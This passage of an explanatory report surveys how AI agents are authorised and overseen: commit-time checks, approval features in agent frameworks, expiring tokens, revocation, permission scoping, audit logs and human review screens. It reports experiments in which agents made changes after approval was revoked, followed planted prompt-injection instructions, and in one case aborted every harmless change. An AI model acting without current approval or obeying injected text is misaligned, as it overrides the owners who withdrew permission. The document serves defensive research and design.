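One experiment used three shop tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent had to change an address, process a return or cancel an order. Santos-Grueiro added an approval that the account owner could revoke, and revoked it just before the agent's first change to the database. In the runs without a commit-time check, every model except Qwen made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the benchmark's official scorer gave each of these runs full credit. Qwen, which rarely finished a task, made one change after its approval was revoked and got credit for that too.

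The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so it can't distinguish a permitted change from a forbidden one. A company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score therefore doesn't learn whether the agent respects a withdrawn approval. But in the runs where an agent asked about the approval and got a notice that the owner had revoked it, the agent never made the change.

A larger study compared ways for agents to find out that an approval no longer held. In each of 18 tasks, the agent was instructed to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner revoked the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the status. As before, there was no commit-time check. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change.

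| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

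Most of the "no signal" column does not show disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the record, but the models with complete data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of them.

The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped most where the model used it most. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs, and its total fell from 30 to 22. Qwen never checked, and its total stayed the same. A company that revokes an approval should notify the agent, because most of the models checked in fewer than half of their runs.

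Even the best result in the table depends on timing, since an owner can always revoke an approval just after the agent last looked. Santos-Grueiro therefore ran the same tasks with the check made at the commit, and no unauthorised change went through. That result was guaranteed, because the check and the scoring apply the same rule.

The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of the protected runs, a legitimate way forward remained, such as reading the record again and renewing the request. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it every time its provider let it answer.

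In another experiment, agents on OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, had to fix an old bug in a widely used code library, test the fix and publish it. While each agent worked, the owner revoked permission to publish to production, the live version that customers use. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did the task four times under every condition. When the publishing service checked only that the code was consistent, it accepted all 12 forbidden publications. The code passed its tests every time, so quality checks would not have caught the problem.

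With a commit-time check, the service accepted none of the forbidden publications and all 12 that were still permitted. After a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 cases and stopped in one. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, which suggests that a refusal disrupts the work less when the agent already knows what to do next. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

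Santos-Grueiro also tried leaving the decision to the model. Each model received the software's verdict on whether its evidence was still valid, then chose to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 changes that the software had marked as invalid. The other four models rarely committed invalid changes, but they also aborted many harmless ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54. Software that compares version numbers would have made neither mistake.

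The check itself takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the typical first check, compared with a simpler program that received the same evidence. The whole path, including the reservation and the write, took about 50 milliseconds with either program.

All of these studies are small. Most of the tasks were synthetic, the service study ran each task once under each condition, and Santos-Grueiro wrote the approval policies himself. The studies still show that capable agents often continue when they no longer have approval, and that this can happen without ill intent from the user or the model's maker.

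### How agent frameworks store a pending call

Most developers start from a framework, a library that runs the agent's loop, and the popular frameworks have approval features. The developer marks certain tools as needing approval, sometimes only in certain cases. An example in Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* requires a manager's approval only for reimbursements above 1,000. When the model proposes a call that needs approval, the framework pauses and sends the tool's name and arguments to whoever decides.

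The frameworks differ in what they do next. LangChain, which makes a popular open-source framework, documents a saved state that a developer can keep in a database. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describe other arrangements. Cloudflare's row in the table covers its method for code that a model has written.

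| Framework | Where the pending call waits | How the framework matches decision and call | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | In the saved state | By position in a list or, in a newer mode, by an ID for each call | The tool runs with the original or edited arguments |
| OpenAI | In a run state that the developer can save to a file, database or queue | By the ID of the call | The run continues from where it stopped |
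| Microsoft | In the response that ends the run | Through a reply created from the request | The developer starts a new run with the same session or the full history |
| Cloudflare | In a durable log | By the ID of the execution | The code runs again, takes finished calls from the log and makes the approved one |

Matching decisions to calls by ID is safer when several calls are waiting for approval. If Alice approves the first and third of three payments and rejects the second, a list of her decisions works only if every program between her screen and the framework keeps them in order. LangChain recommends the newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

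LangChain also lets the reviewer edit the arguments, reject the call with an explanation, or answer in place of the tool. It advises keeping edits small, because a large edit can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. Changing Friday to Monday is probably safe, but to replace the supplier, it would be better to reject the call and explain why.

Some approvals cover more than one call. In OpenAI's framework, a reviewer can approve every use of a tool for the rest of the run, much like the "Always allow" button in Mistral's Work. The framework saves this decision with the run, so the approval still applies if the run pauses on Tuesday and resumes on Thursday.

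Long waits for approval cause problems too. Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months, and its examples include a reminder after four hours, escalation to a manager after a day and a limit of seven days. OpenAI suggests saving a version marker with a paused run, because the developer may change the model, the prompt or the tool's definition before anyone answers. In Cloudflare's example for actions that need several approvers, the program applies the accountant's two-signature rule by refusing a second approval from the same person.

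These features hold a call until a person releases it, but they do less to establish that the approval still applies when the tool runs. When Santos-Grueiro examined recent versions, neither LangChain's approval component nor the OpenHands toolkit rechecked the approval policy or outside conditions at that moment. OpenAI's framework looked up a decision tied to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments. This binds the approval to the call, but it would not detect an outside change such as a new credit note.

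A company can add the missing checks around the tools and in the system that receives the change. Santos-Grueiro did this for LangChain in 187 lines of code, without modifying the framework. In one set of tests, the five models attempted 131 changes. The added checks allowed all 62 that had a current approval for that exact change and refused the other 69. Sometimes an agent made its own approval stale by proposing two changes to one ticket in a single batch. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, so the approval for the second was out of date.

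Another option is to build approval into the business system's own tools. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 such tools. Before a tool changes anything, it can return a preview of the result. If the risk is above a set level, the system suspends the request, saves a snapshot of its parameters and continues only after approval. After the change, the tool rereads the record and compares it with the intended result. For invoice 4417, this check would show whether the payment entered Monday's run.

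### Proving who approved

So far the approver has been Alice, but a framework doesn't necessarily ensure that. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject an action, so the decision may come from a program. If the approve button appears in a browser that the agent controls, the agent could press it. Biometric Update recommends that confirming a risky action require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical key.

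One way to do this is to ask for approval through a separate channel, using a technical standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The application that needs approval tells an identity service who has to decide. The service sends a request to that person's own device, usually a phone. If the person agrees, the service gives the application a token as proof. The agent has no part in the exchange between the service and the device, so it can't answer on the person's behalf.

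IBM describes a system it built with Auth0, an identity service provider, and Yubico, a maker of physical security keys. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it is routine. Routine actions go ahead. For a risky one, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the responsible person a request with the details, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the person also has to tap a YubiKey, which produces a cryptographic signature when touched.

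IBM's account is a vendor's description and contains no test results. The separate channel addresses a real weakness, since a program can imitate a click much more easily than a finger touching a hardware key. But a tap proves only that somebody touched the key. To show that it was Alice, the key also needs a PIN or a fingerprint. Approving forty routine supplier emails a day this way would take a lot of effort, so the method makes most sense for large payments and changes to bank details.

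Proof of identity also has to be tied to the action. Suppose Alice's phone shows a transfer of $500,000 to Vendor X, and she taps the key to approve it. If the payment system then receives an instruction with the right amount but a different account number, the payment is wrong even though her approval is genuine. To catch this, the system has to compare that account number with the one Alice approved, which it can do only if the approval request included the account number.

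## How does expiring access work, and what can outlast it?

An approval covers a single action, such as sending the reply about invoice 4417. To draft that reply, the agent first has to read the invoice and the warehouse receipt. Nobody has time to approve every read, so companies control reads with time-limited access.

### One grant from start to finish

Security teams call this just-in-time access, because a person or program has no permission until a task needs it. For invoice 4417, it could work like this:

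1. The agent identifies itself to an authorization server, the program that issues access. It uses an identity of its own, not Alice's login. One way to provide this is SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs identities they can prove cryptographically.
2. The agent asks to read invoice 4417 and its delivery records on Alice's behalf, in order to answer the supplier's email.
3. The server applies the company's policy. It checks that Alice may read these records, that this agent may act for her, and that answering a supplier is a good enough reason to open an invoice.
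4. The server issues a token, a short signed text that states who may use it, for what and until when.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The ledger software checks the token's signature, permissions and expiry time, returns the record and logs the request.
6. Once the token expires, the ledger refuses further requests. If the agent still needs access, it starts again at step 2.

Because the agent has to start again, the server has to apply the policy again. If Alice moved to another department at noon, the server can refuse the agent's next request even if nobody remembered to cancel its access.

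### What the OAuth standards contribute

OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without knowing that person's password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on OAuth, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three OAuth extensions, Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and token revocation, cover different parts of an access grant.

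Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another. The agent's software can hand over two tokens, one representing Alice and one representing the agent, and receive a new token that identifies both. The new token can permit much less than Alice's. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, another exchange can narrow the permission further and record who delegated to whom. But the standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower, because that depends on the company's policy.

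Rich Authorization Requests let an agent request access more precisely. An ordinary OAuth request names a scope, a short label such as "invoices.read", which usually covers every invoice the user can see. A rich request has separate fields for the type of record, the action and the identifier, so the agent can ask to read only invoice 4417. For a payment, the fields could include the amount and the payee. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of a NIST post from August 2026, lists this extension among the tools for fitting an agent's permissions to its work. The ledger also has to enforce the extra fields. If it checks only for the word "invoices", a token for one invoice gives access to all of them.

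Token revocation lets a program request that the authorization server cancel a token before it expires. But many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. To prevent this, the ledger can check each token with the server, which adds a step to every request, or the server can send out a list of revoked tokens.

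### How long access lasts after someone withdraws it

Suppose the server issues a 60-minute token at 09:00, and Alice's manager decides at 09:10 to withdraw the agent's access. Unless someone revokes the token and the ledger receives the revocation, the agent can continue for another 50 minutes, until 10:00. With five-minute tokens, the server can stop issuing new ones after 09:10, and the last token expires by 09:15, at most five minutes after the manager's decision.

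Shorter tokens make the agent more dependent on the authorization server. With five-minute tokens instead of hour-long ones, the agent needs at least twelve an hour, and its work stops within five minutes if the server breaks down. Many programs also receive a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets them obtain new access tokens. If the server accepts the refresh token without checking the policy again, the agent in effect has standing access, renewed every five minutes.

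The single-use reservations in commit-time authorization, which an approval system issues and the ledger uses up, can be shorter still. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how late the ledger can use one:

time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

Here τ is the reservation's lifetime, and ε is the maximum error of either system's clock. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and a clock error of 0.5 seconds, the limit is 31 seconds. The worst case occurs when the approval system's clock is half a second fast and the ledger's clock is half a second slow. At noon, the approval system's clock shows 12:00:00.5, so the system sets the expiry to 12:00:30.5. The ledger's clock doesn't show that time until the true time is 12:00:31.

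During those 31 seconds, the reservation still works even if someone revokes the approval behind it. The ledger does check the invoice's version, so a new credit note would block the change. For a revoked approval to stop the change immediately, the approval system would need a way to revoke reservations, or the two systems would have to coordinate the commit.

A company can shorten a reservation's lifetime only if its software can still use the reservation before it expires. Santos-Grueiro ran sixteen workers inside one program on a desktop computer and let each reservation last 100 milliseconds. Almost none of the changes went through, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after it was issued. In a test on cloud machines, with each worker running as a separate program, more than 95% went through. A longer lifetime didn't help when all sixteen workers tried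 to change the same record, because the first change gave the record a new version number, which invalidated the other fifteen reservations.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Tokens that connect one business application to another often last much longer than an hour. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen such tokens, which linked customers' Salesforce accounts to Drift, a website chat product from the sales-software firm Salesloft. Between 8 August and at least 18 August, the attackers used these OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, where the companies kept sales and support records. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

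The attackers had valid tokens, and Salesforce accepted them as it would have from Drift. The theft didn't involve an error by an AI agent. Short-lived access tokens limit this kind of theft, unless the thief also has the refresh token. DPoP, an OAuth extension, also helps protect against it by tying a token to a private key, so a thief needs both.

According to Google, the attackers searched the exported data for passwords and for access keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any of these. If an employee had pasted a password into a support case, the company had to find and change it.

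### What keeps running after access ends

Ordinary work can also leave something behind that continues after a token expires.

| What remains | Example | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | At 17:58, the agent asks a document service to send 300 supplier statements | The service checked the token when it accepted the job and doesn't check again |
| Derived credential | The agent exchanges its token for one that opens the archive | The new token has its own expiry time |
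| Scheduled trigger | The agent sets up a payment reminder for every Monday | The scheduler runs it with its own credential |
| Accepted operation | A courier accepts a collection for tomorrow | The courier needs no further permission |

Work that an agent has handed to another system may continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a company that cancels a task, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit. But a queue on another system has already accepted a message, and a worker process there can still act on it. Common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

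Deleting everything the agent started would cause a different problem. Suppose Alice's task and a colleague's task share a background worker. Switching off the worker would interrupt the colleague's task, but leaving it running might let Alice's task continue under a permission the company has withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, from which every later token and job derives. The system is quiescent for that root when nothing that depends on it can cause a new change.

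The protocol begins with a cut, when a central record marks the grant as retired. From then on, no one can issue or extend access under it. A mail server or courier system could still accept earlier work, so each of these systems also installs a fence, a check that rejects any later request relying on the retired grant. If a request arrives between the cut and the fence, the receiving system may accept it but must issue a receipt so that the request appears in the final account.

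The protocol also matches every message one system sent with a record that another system accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Without this step, two systems could report empty queues while a message was still travelling between them. If the colleague's grant is enough for some of the shared work, the protocol transfers that work to it without changing what the work does. Work that needs both grants has to stop.

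The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a system doesn't reply, the result stays indeterminate however long the company waits, because a silent system could be idle or still working.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all came out as they had specified in advance. In five of them, a program had already scheduled a change when someone tried to stop it. Cancelling the task failed to stop the change in the two cases that relied on it, and a cut without a fence failed in the one case that used it. A cut with a fence stopped the change in the other two. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to break the rules.

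These results show that the logic works as designed, but not that a company could use it. The tests ran in a local program with no outside services, and the "changes" were harmless entries in a file of records. In practice, every service that can make a change would have to support the protocol, and a service that couldn't list or block its pending work would leave the result indeterminate. The protocol also can't undo a change made before the fence or remove information the agent has already read.

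A company can use parts of the idea without the full protocol. It can record which grant created each job, give scheduled tasks an end date and have services check the grant again when a job runs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that findings from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents listed credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. Agents can reach many connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough to contain them.

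### Fitting access to the task

An agent can still do a lot of harm with a five-minute token if the token gives it access to every record in the company. The token's permissions therefore need to fit the task, and a person or a system has to decide what each task needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software can make that decision. The system has three layers. The first is a fixed list of the permissions each department may ever use. The second is a classifier, a small language model trained to predict from a task's description which permissions it needs. The third is a few rules that forbid risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

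The test used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

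However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that a task needs, averaged over the permission types. No setting met both conditions. In the main comparison between the classifier and Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model given six examples, Haiku left 11 tasks without a permission they needed and the classifier left 21. But Haiku gave unnecessary permissions to 42 tasks, compared with 23 for the classifier.

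The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the system's benefit because it counts the removal of necessary permissions as a success. It also compares the system with an agent that has every permission, whereas many companies already limit access by department. Even compared with the department ceilings, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

Some of the errors came from how the permissions were defined. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for "Read the database", a single permission that covers both sensitive and non-sensitive data. Even a perfect classifier could not grant access to one kind of data without the other. Splitting the permission would probably help more than using a larger model.

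The rules against risky combinations had no effect while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying these rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission.

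Noyan compared lists of permissions and had no agents carry out the tasks, so the loss of completed work in this study is an estimate. In a real company, an agent without a permission it needs might ask for it and then finish the job. But if this happens in one task out of five, people will have many extra requests to answer.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested what correctly chosen permissions can stop, leaving aside how to choose them. In 128 invented scenarios, an agent received an ordinary task involving files, calendars, email or payments, and then read text containing instructions to do something else. Hagverdiyev recorded the agent's next request and submitted it under a broad token and under three kinds of permission limited to the task. Reusing the same request kept the comparison fair, since a model may choose a different action each time it runs.

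Across 6,374 valid decisions, the five models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 of these requests succeeded. The rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With the limited permissions, none of the requests outside the tasks succeeded, and the system didn't block any request that the task allowed.

A working permission check should produce this perfect result, because Hagverdiyev specified the correct permissions for every scenario. The experiment therefore did not involve the difficulty that kept Noyan's system from completing about a fifth of its tasks. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. More capable models might follow the planted instructions less often and so need the check less often, but this would not affect whether the check worked.

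The main experiment did not measure whether the agents finished their work. After a refusal, between 54% and 100% of their next steps were safe, depending on the model and the type of permission, but doing nothing could count as a safe step. A smaller test on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, measured completion. When the agent might encounter planted instructions, it completed the task in 5 of 24 runs with broad access and 6 of 24 with limited access. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of the runs with broad access and in none with limited access. The agent completed too few runs in either case to show whether limited access prevents much useful work.

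Limited permissions also don't prevent an agent from repeating an allowed action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. A permission to pay invoice 4417 should therefore cover only one payment, and the payment system has to track whether that payment has been made.

### What the access log has to record

If the agent opens an invoice that has nothing to do with its task, the company needs to find out how this happened. A line such as "Alice, invoice 4418, 13:52" isn't much help, since it may describe Alice or an agent using her login. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that an authorization system should establish whose authority each tool call uses, for which task, through which chain of delegation and on which system. For the reading of invoice 4417, a useful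 log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it lets the company find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, instance 27 | Whether a person or an agent acted |
| Person represented | Alice | Whose authority the agent used |
| Task | Answer the supplier's query about invoice 4417 | Whether the agent needed the record |
| Resource | Invoice 4417, version 12 | What the agent saw |
| Action | Read, allowed | Whether it read or changed the record, and whether the ledger refused |
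| Time | Tuesday, 13:52:07 | Whether the access came before or after a withdrawal |
| Approval reference | Grant 881 | Which decision permitted the access |

The log should also record refused requests, because a series of them can show that an agent has strayed from its task or that its permissions are too narrow. When the mail system sends the reply, the approval reference should point to Alice's approval of that exact message. If one agent hands work to another, the log should record the whole chain. The log should identify each token by a reference number and omit the token itself, because anyone who can read the log might be able to use the token.

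The services that receive the agent's requests should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. A model's explanation of why it opened an invoice may help an investigator, but it is more text from the model and may be wrong. The ledger's record that the agent opened the invoice is much better evidence.

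### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn these practices into common guidance. Booth and colleagues published their draft in February 2026 and asked companies how to identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions to a person's authorization. They also raised the problem of applying least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, which also affected Noyan's classifier.

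In August, NIST published Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), which warns against repeating old security mistakes. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes its list of poor practices, which includes sharing credentials, relying on static tokens and granting overly broad access. The list also includes asking people for too many approvals, so NIST doesn't regard a human check as a substitute for good permissions. In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidance on protecting access tokens from misuse.

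NIST followed this in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the paper's ten principles call for each agent to have its own identity, minimal access that is temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. More than 600 responses to the February paper helped shape the principles. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

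## Do reviewers catch the mistakes that reach them?

Alice may have approved a mistake even if she has proved who she is and the mail system sends exactly what she approved. In two experiments from 2026, people who judged an agent's actions one at a time approved 40% and 55% of the proposals they should have stopped. Better screens seemed to help, but reviewers using the best one still approved about a quarter of the bad proposals.

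These figures are unsafe approval rates, meaning the share of proposals that break the stated rules but that reviewers approve. A reviewer who rejects everything scores a perfect zero, so the rate means little without the share of legitimate proposals that the same reviewer approved.

### When every step is allowed

Some mistakes are hard to catch because nothing is wrong with the approval request itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

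The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The reviewer can see the problem only if they know that the user allowed the auditor to see only totals and that the agent built this file from raw rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. A payment to a forbidden recipient, by contrast, is a local violation, because the reviewer can spot it from the request alone.

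Cordon deals with such cases by tracing where data came from and blocking the commit. Hossain and colleagues ask what a person would need to see to make the decision. They propose four design principles for an approval screen:

1. Restate the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
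3. State the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps in one place.
4. Link each claim to the events that support it, and show any missing evidence as missing.

They built a screen on these principles, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). For the auditor's file, it shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The screen does not mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction quoted above it.

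### Four screens compared

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20, each of which used a different screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 proposals, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The invented tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means more effort.

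| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | Also the exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier steps, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
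| CCL | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The first two screens left out the user's restriction, and reviewers can hardly enforce a rule they can't see. The extra facts also slowed reviewers, who spent more than twice as long on each decision with the log as with the conventional prompt.

It is much less certain that arranging the same facts differently helps. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the proposals, the researchers estimate that CCL lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so CCL may have made no difference. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with CCL and answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% against 76.7%),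 though the difference in correct answers could also be due to chance.

CCL did not help reviewers with the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals of this kind with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

The analysis was exploratory because the researchers did not register a plan for it beforehand. They also gave the volunteers only correct summaries. A confident but wrong summary might mislead a reviewer more than a plain log would, and the researchers recommend testing this next.

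### Can software find the consequence?

CCL can warn a reviewer only about consequences found by the monitor, the software behind it. The monitor keeps a record of the task and traces where files came from, as Cordon does. It compares the pending action with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor examined 120 moments at which an agent was about to break a rule and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alarms. It caught 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so cumulative violations were harder for the monitor to catch, as they were for people.

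The monitor needed both its running record of the task and the user's restriction. Without the record, it caught 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the restriction, it caught 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15. A general warning that an action looks sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own rule.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. They used two small open models as agents, each in 120 runs with planted instructions. Runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

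These results assume that the monitor has a complete record of what the agent does. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of legitimate work completed to 76.7%. Many business applications report only some of what happens inside them, so a company's monitor could easily have an incomplete record too. The researchers suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing, but they have not tested this.

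### How people use approvals at work

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval requests in 15 of 21 production agent systems. Users handle these requests differently as they gain experience.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws partly on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

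Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. That seems plausible, though the company acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare code before releasing it. By contrast, a clerk who interrupts an agent just after it has released a payment is too late to prevent a mistake.

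The company also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from the context of each call. Manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. "Involved" also doesn't have to mean that someone approved the action.

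The 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls in this sample. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, while finance and customer service each contributed at most a few per cent. An agent that mainly writes to suppliers and prepares payments would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions.

Anthropic's records don't show how carefully people read a request before approving it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people about this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, first interviewing 18 software practitioners and then running a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything. These are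 self-reports, so people may be less careful than they say.

Their attention did depend on the request. About 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% when the request was unexpected. These habits would help with a sudden request to delete a folder, but less with report.csv, because the user expects the agent to send the auditor a file.

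Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing many. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users, but this does not prove fatigue. If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also have a 93% approval rate. A company that tracks only its approval rate therefore can't tell whether its reviewers are reading the requests.

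Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. These include the 31 with uninformative prompts and 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking, so six must have involved both. More of the reports involved model errors (168) or weaknesses in the surrounding software (218).

The 105 reports can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely post about an agent that behaved well. In most of the 80 automatic approvals, there was no screen on which a user could have missed a warning. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

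### Three causes of a bad approval

When a reviewer approves a bad proposal, the remedy depends on the cause. There may have been too many requests to read, the request may have contained too little information, or the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge or authority to refuse it.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence that it reduces bad approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Ask less often, using standing rules, automatic screening or one review at the end | One experiment cut the number of requests, but bad approvals did not fall |
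| Too little information | Show the restriction, the exact action and its consequence | Reviewers with more facts approved fewer unsafe proposals, but the benefit of arranging the facts is uncertain |
| Too little knowledge or authority | Send the request to someone who understands the matter and is free to refuse | Indirect evidence on knowledge from studies of experts, and no test of authority |

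*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of fewer requests on 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The user's instructions required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

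One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had flagged for review, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
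|---|---|---|---|
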